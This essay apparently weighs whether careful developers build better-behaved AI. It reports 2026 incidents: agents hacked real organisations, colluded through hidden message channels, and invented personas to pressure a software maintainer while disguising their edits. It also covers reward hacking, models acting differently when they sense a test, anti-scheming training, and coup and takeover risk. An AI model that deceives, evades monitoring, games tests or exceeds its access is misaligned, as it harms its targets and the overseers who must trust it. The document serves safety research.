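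The companies with the two highest grades made the seven models that cheated least. This is the best evidence so far that careful developers get better-behaved systems, but there are other possible explanations, such as capability. OpenAI and Anthropic also make the most capable models, and a capable agent has less need to cheat because it can more often do the task properly. Google's three models have cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so we can't predict a model's behaviour very well from its developer.

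Which developer does best also depends on the type of failure being tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models did best in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. An open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%.

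Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model got the best score for cheating. There is no sign that this affected the results, but another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

### What went wrong in 2026

Tests put models in artificial situations, but in 2026 AI agents also harmed or targeted real organisations, usually while a developer was training or testing the agents.

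The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* says it went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

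In another case, OpenAI agents working on tasks used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some posed as its administrator. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

Anthropic's systems did similar things. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Google has also reported AI hacking incidents, according to Common Dreams.

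AISI's own incident allows the closest comparison between developers because several models attempted the same challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
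| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited what it had written earlier to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. AISI has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, but in its report it called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent acting, without specific instructions, in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

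### What the counts can tell us

AISI's figures seem to count against the view that careful developers get better-behaved systems, because Mythos 5, the model from the top-rated company, did by far the worst. Mythos 5 had more runs than Sol, but that explains little of the gap, since it took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs and Sol did so in 3%. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this behaviour, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

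However, the runs weren't independent. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left accounts and instructions where others could find them, and later agents used them, so one bad run may have led to several more. In AISI's much larger set of cheating tests, Sol did slightly worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

An agent has to be quite good at hacking and persuasion to do any of this, so the five models with clean records may have behaved well or may just have got stuck earlier. To tell which, we would have to compare models with similar abilities or count attempts that failed early.

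Public reports from the companies are even harder to compare, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and discloses 8, and another has 20 and discloses 2. The first would look four times worse to the public, even though it had half as many incidents. Some gap like this is likely as long as companies decide for themselves what to investigate and publish. OpenAI and Anthropic also run enormous numbers of agents, which gives them more chances for something to go wrong.

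### Failures of care, method or test set-up

AISI accepts part of the blame for its own incident. To see what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet this way, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

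These choices gave the agents the opportunity but don't explain why they took it. Some behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. No one told them to deceive people, and a well-aligned agent would have reported that it was stuck. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, and the evidence so far is mixed. An agent that believed the volunteer was part of a simulation would be less alarming, though its developers would still have failed to make it check.

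People were partly careless in how they ran the tests. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it happened, and it admits that it didn't reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Better monitoring would have limited the damage in both cases, even without any progress in alignment.

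But AISI exists to find dangers like this, and its staff are presumably at least as cautious as those of a typical AI company. They were unprepared because their precautions suited earlier models. Careful developers have to update their precautions as fast as the models change. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about unexpected changes, though here people noticed in time to correct their mistake.

The agents' conduct itself resulted mainly from inadequate training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried to train their models to stay within their instructions, and both failed in some unusual situations, as we would expect if no one has solved alignment. It doesn't follow that the two companies' models are equally bad, and a company that made no attempt might well have done worse. We can't tell from these incidents, because they mostly involve models from the two companies with the highest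 grades.

### Whether effort improves behaviour

Comparing companies leaves too many other differences in play. It is more informative to change how one model is trained and see what happens.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to recall written rules against secretly working against people and to reason about those rules before acting (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They then tested the models in a wide range of situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

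That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, and each model was otherwise much the same before and after the training, so the training must have caused it. Part of the improvement may only apply to tests, though. After the training, the models' output more often mentioned that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought this. A developer that measured only the final rate of covert actions could easily overestimate how much it had achieved.

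OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show.

AISI's tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra, without its hacking filters, carried out an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the test took place in a simulation. The results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Astra may be better behaved in everyday coding but also more able, or more prone, to finish an attack during a difficult hacking task. Rare but skilled misbehaviour could be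 more dangerous than frequent minor cheating.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, then got the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem in the meantime, but the newer model may also be better at recognising tests. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which summarises a report from The Decoder.

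Developers' effort seems to reduce misbehaviour in current models. The Apollo experiment is the best evidence because it compares the same models with and without the training. A developer that skips such work will probably have worse-behaved agents. This is enough to reject the claim that today's models are equally dangerous whoever builds them, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to defend that claim, since theirs is about superintelligence.

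### From today's models to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that success with today's models will carry over, because people can still catch these models cheating and retrain them. We would expect a low rate of detected cheating from a system that had learned to be honest, but also from one that had learned to hide what it was doing. Training could even teach a system to hide its cheating, if developers punish only the cheating they detect.

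A large difference between developers could also disappear if a single failure is fatal and a system has many chances to fail. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the rates in Gray Swan's test were the chances of a fatal act at each independent critical opportunity.

| Chance of failure each time | At least one failure in 10 opportunities | In 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 55% |
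| 4.1% (the rate for Claude Opus 5.5) | 34% | 98% |
| 50.9% (the rate for Grok 4.7) | over 99% | virtually certain |

With 10 opportunities, the choice of developer makes a large difference. With 100, two of the three systems almost certainly fail and the best one probably does. With 1,000, all three would almost certainly fail. Real rates of fatal acts should be far lower, because most cheating on ordinary tasks is nothing like an attempt to seize power and Gray Swan designed its scenarios to tempt models. But a system with any constant failure rate above zero will almost certainly fail if it gets enough opportunities. To make superintelligence safe, a developer would have to reduce the rate to nearly zero or ensure that no single failure was fatal.

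Small changes in conditions can also change behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% if the cheat had been accepted, and 34% even if an AI reviewer had rejected it. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. A developer that tested its agents one at a time could therefore be badly misled about how a large group of them would behave, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Moving from current models to superintelligence would change far more than whether agents can see one another's work.

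People who expect care to keep helping can cite the same study. Vaid found this weakness in controlled experiments, and a developer that reads his results can test agents in groups and keep bad examples away from them. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access because of its own incident. As in Christiano's comparison with breeding, a careful developer can check each generation, drop the methods that no longer work and pass on what it has learned, while a careless one learns much less from the same generations.

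This reply depends on failures staying visible and correctable for long enough. It is much weaker if capabilities jump during an intelligence explosion, or if models learn to recognise tests faster than researchers learn to disguise them. Hubinger, writing in September, was not convinced by the evidence accumulating at Anthropic that the company was clearly on track to align a superintelligence.

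Some future results would support the view that careful practices carry over to more capable models. Before training a more capable model, a developer could predict how often it would misbehave in particular situations, and outside evaluators could then check the prediction in settings the model didn't recognise as tests. If careful developers' predictions stayed accurate over several generations, and the gap in behaviour between their models and careless developers' models didn't shrink, we would have good reason to expect care to matter for somewhat stronger systems too.

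The sceptics would gain support if methods that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, or if the gap between developers shrank as their models became more capable. It would be especially worrying if researchers examined the internals of a model with an excellent test record and found that it behaved well only because it expected to be watched. AISI found that pre-release Astra attacked more often than Sol, even though OpenAI's results for Astra on everyday tasks were better. This is a small piece of evidence for the sceptics, but it involves one pair of models with their filters switched off, and later versions may have reversed the result.

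## When the builder's character does matter

If alignment succeeds, a developer's intentions will matter more, because its AI will carry them out. The formula for a single developer's risk includes misuse only when the superintelligence stays under control. Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are equally good at alignment. Using the figures from the earlier illustrations, the chance of catastrophic misuse if the AI obeys its developer is 5% for the careful developer and 50% for the reckless one.

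| Chance of losing control, for both | Total risk, careful developer | Total risk, reckless developer | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.25% | 97.5% | 2.25 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75% | 22.5 points |
| 10% | 14.5% | 55% | 40.5 points |

Better alignment makes both developers safer, but it helps the reckless one much less. In the bottom row, misuse accounts for more than four fifths of the reckless developer's risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real situation is like the top row or worse. In *Aligned to whom?* they say that choosing whose values to give a superintelligence is a problem "that, frankly, we would love to have".

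### How alignment can help people do harm

The table assumes that alignment research doesn't change what people do with an obedient system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some alignment research makes misuse easier. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which someone planning an attack would also want. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply undo this. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their Constitutional AI paper that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

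Another technique, representation engineering, finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and lets a developer weaken that trait as easily as strengthen it. It requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly gives power to developers, anyone who steals a model, and anyone who can give developers orders.

Alignment research would be harmful overall only if it greatly increased the risk of misuse. Suppose the research cuts the chance of losing control from 50% to 30%, and a system that stays under control initially has a 20% chance of being catastrophically misused. The chance of misuse would have to rise above about 43% for the research to make the world less safe.

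Some work could reduce both dangers. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, which could block jailbreaks without making the model more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about governance, such as outside risk assessments, legal liability and checks on who buys access. They also want less competition between developers, since racing makes both kinds of catastrophe more likely.

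### The case for a democratic lead

A dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse to shoot their neighbours. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI would remove this limit on repression. He describes four tools that a government could use:

- swarms of armed drones that could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen around
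- surveillance that reads all electronic communications and identifies people who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so
- personalised propaganda from AI agents that get to know people over years
- strategic advice on how to use the other three to seize power

China's government already does some of this. In Xinjiang, according to Anthropic, state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. China has also exported this kind of technology to other autocracies. Frontier AI would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

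A large lead might also decide wars. Amodei compares a country without AI geniuses, facing a rival with a data centre full of them, to mice at war with humans. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker country, because AI might disable the satellites that warn of an attack. The rival might also take it over through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that clearly called for a nuclear response. The weaker country would need comparably powerful AI to defend itself against drones, hacking and propaganda. An intelligence explosion might put the leader so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

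The worst result would be a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Many past dictatorships fell because their soldiers changed sides or a foreign army invaded. An obedient AI police force wouldn't change sides, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. A government that gained these tools might later decide to use them, so this argument doesn't depend on China's present aims. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, because it would give the dictator more reliable enforcers.

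### What a lead might not achieve

A country can be ahead in AI without dominating anyone. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more effectively in its economy and security services. A lead of a few months can still be valuable. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, China's government would have had first use of a system that autonomously finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks.

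A democratic lead would do less for people who already live under a dictatorship. Amodei warns that the world could divide into autocratic empires, none able to overpower the others but each repressing its own people. A government doesn't need the world's best model to repress its people. If China stayed two years behind the United States, its police would get each new tool two years later. Amodei hopes that democracies with much better AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but they would have to keep their lead and use it for that purpose.

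### Coups in the country that wins

A small group could also use AI to seize power in a democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider this risk about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and the model might hide that loyalty until the army was relying on it. Or a few people might have sole access to systems better than any human at hacking and strategy. Whoever took over a leading country this way might then be able to take over the world.

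Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of threats, after the Chinese Communist Party. Laws and norms usually stop a democracy's army and spies from acting against its citizens, but he worries that a leader could get around these limits more easily if only a few people were needed to operate the AI systems. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

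Existing law may not be enough to enforce those limits. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. The government would once have struggled to sort through so many recordings, but with AI it could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

Racing could make a coup easier. If a government rushed to build superintelligence in secret, a few officials and executives would have sole access to the strongest systems. This could raise the chance of misuse even in a careful country that was racing to protect democracy. A coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to restrain it, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself.

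AI companies are on Amodei's list too, although he finds it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one. They have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some could try to brainwash the millions of people who use their products. He ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control them, and suggests that they publicly promise not to do things like stockpile military hardware.

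### Whether a careful developer stays careful

People who want a careful developer to win are also trusting whoever controls it later. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 in a record listing, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). Its new shareholders may care less about its mission than its founders do. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025. A government could also take control of a careful company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that officials could force the company's engineers to retrain an AI on the officials' behalf.

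Suppose the careful developer has a one-in-three chance of becoming as likely to misuse its AI as the reckless one, whose chance of misuse is 50%. The careful developer's overall chance of misuse then rises from 5% to 20%. If each developer also has a 10% chance of losing control, the careful developer's advantage in avoiding both outcomes falls by a third, from 40.5 percentage points to 27.

What happens when an AI changes owners also depends on how its developer aligned it. Some AI systems might keep the goals their makers gave them, while others might do whatever their current owners want. A system with fixed goals could refuse to help new owners misuse it, but people might be unable to correct it if its makers had chosen those goals badly. A system that follows its owners is easier to correct but also easier to misuse, so its safety depends on the character of everyone who ever controls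 it.

Karpf objects to letting Amodei, or the AI industry, set the pace of AI development. He thinks commercial ambition predictably warps even good intentions, and that Anthropic would change its proposals whenever they got in the company's way. He wants the government to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

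The legislation Amodei proposed in November partly answers this, because a law would bind Anthropic whoever ran it. Later that month, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees support giving more capable AI systems some power to make decisions for society. Amodei replied that democratic processes should govern AI, and that safer or more efficient decisions wouldn't justify giving up democratic legitimacy, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). People at a careful company can evidently disagree widely about who should be in charge.

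### When a careful developer's work spreads

Nielsen thinks a well-aligned AI with a good owner would still leave the world in serious danger. An AI capable enough in biology to cure diseases is also capable enough to design a plague. One developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and open-source groups may not want the same limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic. Nielsen fears that AI will help people discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone.

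He also thinks alignment research brings this danger closer. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which drew money and talent into the race. In the same way, a careful developer that makes powerful AI safe to sell may help less careful ones build it sooner.

A careful developer can slow the spread by keeping its models private and giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But it can't stop the spread for long unless somebody prevents everyone else from building comparable AI, and anyone with that much power could become a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar conflict over open models, because publishing a model lets more people misuse it, while keeping the best models in a few hands makes it easier for those few to seize power.

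Nielsen would rather strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he has no complete solution. As a reason for hope, he says that people in 5000 BCE might have expected the world to destroy itself if everyone gained a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it.

### Tyranny compared with extinction

The formulas so far have treated every catastrophe as equally bad. But someone who wants to race to prevent a dictatorship has to decide how much extra extinction risk to accept. Let t be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with extinction, with 1 meaning equally bad. If t is 0.5 and racing lowers the chance of tyranny by 10 percentage points, racing is worth up to 5 percentage points of extra extinction risk.

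The table applies this to a choice between a careful democracy and a reckless dictatorship, with the same chances of misuse as before. It treats losing control as extinction and misuse as tyranny, and assumes that racing makes the democracy 20 percentage points more likely to win. Each cell shows the largest increase in extinction risk worth accepting.

| How bad tyranny is compared with extinction | 10% chance of losing control | 50% chance | 95% chance |
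|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Half as bad | 4 points | 2.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Equally bad | 8 points | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |

If alignment nearly always fails, the dictator would probably lose control of his AI too, so racing to prevent tyranny is worth almost no extra risk, however terrible the tyranny would be. If the democracy's chance of misuse were 20% instead of 5%, every figure in the table would fall by a third.

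There are good reasons to think tyranny is less bad than extinction. Billions of people would still be alive, and many would have lives worth living. People could also recover from it. If a dictatorship had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years and only a 5% chance of lasting 300.

But AI might remove most of the usual causes of collapse. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.01%, the dictatorship would have a 97% chance of lasting 300 years. A permanent tyranny could ruin the lives of far more people than are alive today. If it tortured them, it could be worse than extinction, in which case t would be above 1.

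People might also survive an AI takeover. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that rule by an AI could plausibly be better than rule by a human. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. But he admits that training for economically useful work could make future systems less nice.

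A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better. Another commenter expects AI to have better values than the average person, but is much less certain about AI's values than about a person's. Some AI systems might care about things that seem completely alien to us. An AI that took over would probably have worse values than a typical AI, just as a person who seized the world would probably be worse than a typical person.

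The behaviour of current models is weak evidence for Davidson's view, since a model can be pleasant to its users and still cheat or deceive when it has a reason to. A human ruler would probably want some people alive, whereas an AI might have no use for us. Without better evidence about what AI would do with power, it seems safer to treat losing control as at least as bad as tyranny. On the table's assumptions, even someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction and puts the chance of losing control at only 10% should refuse to race if haste would add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction.
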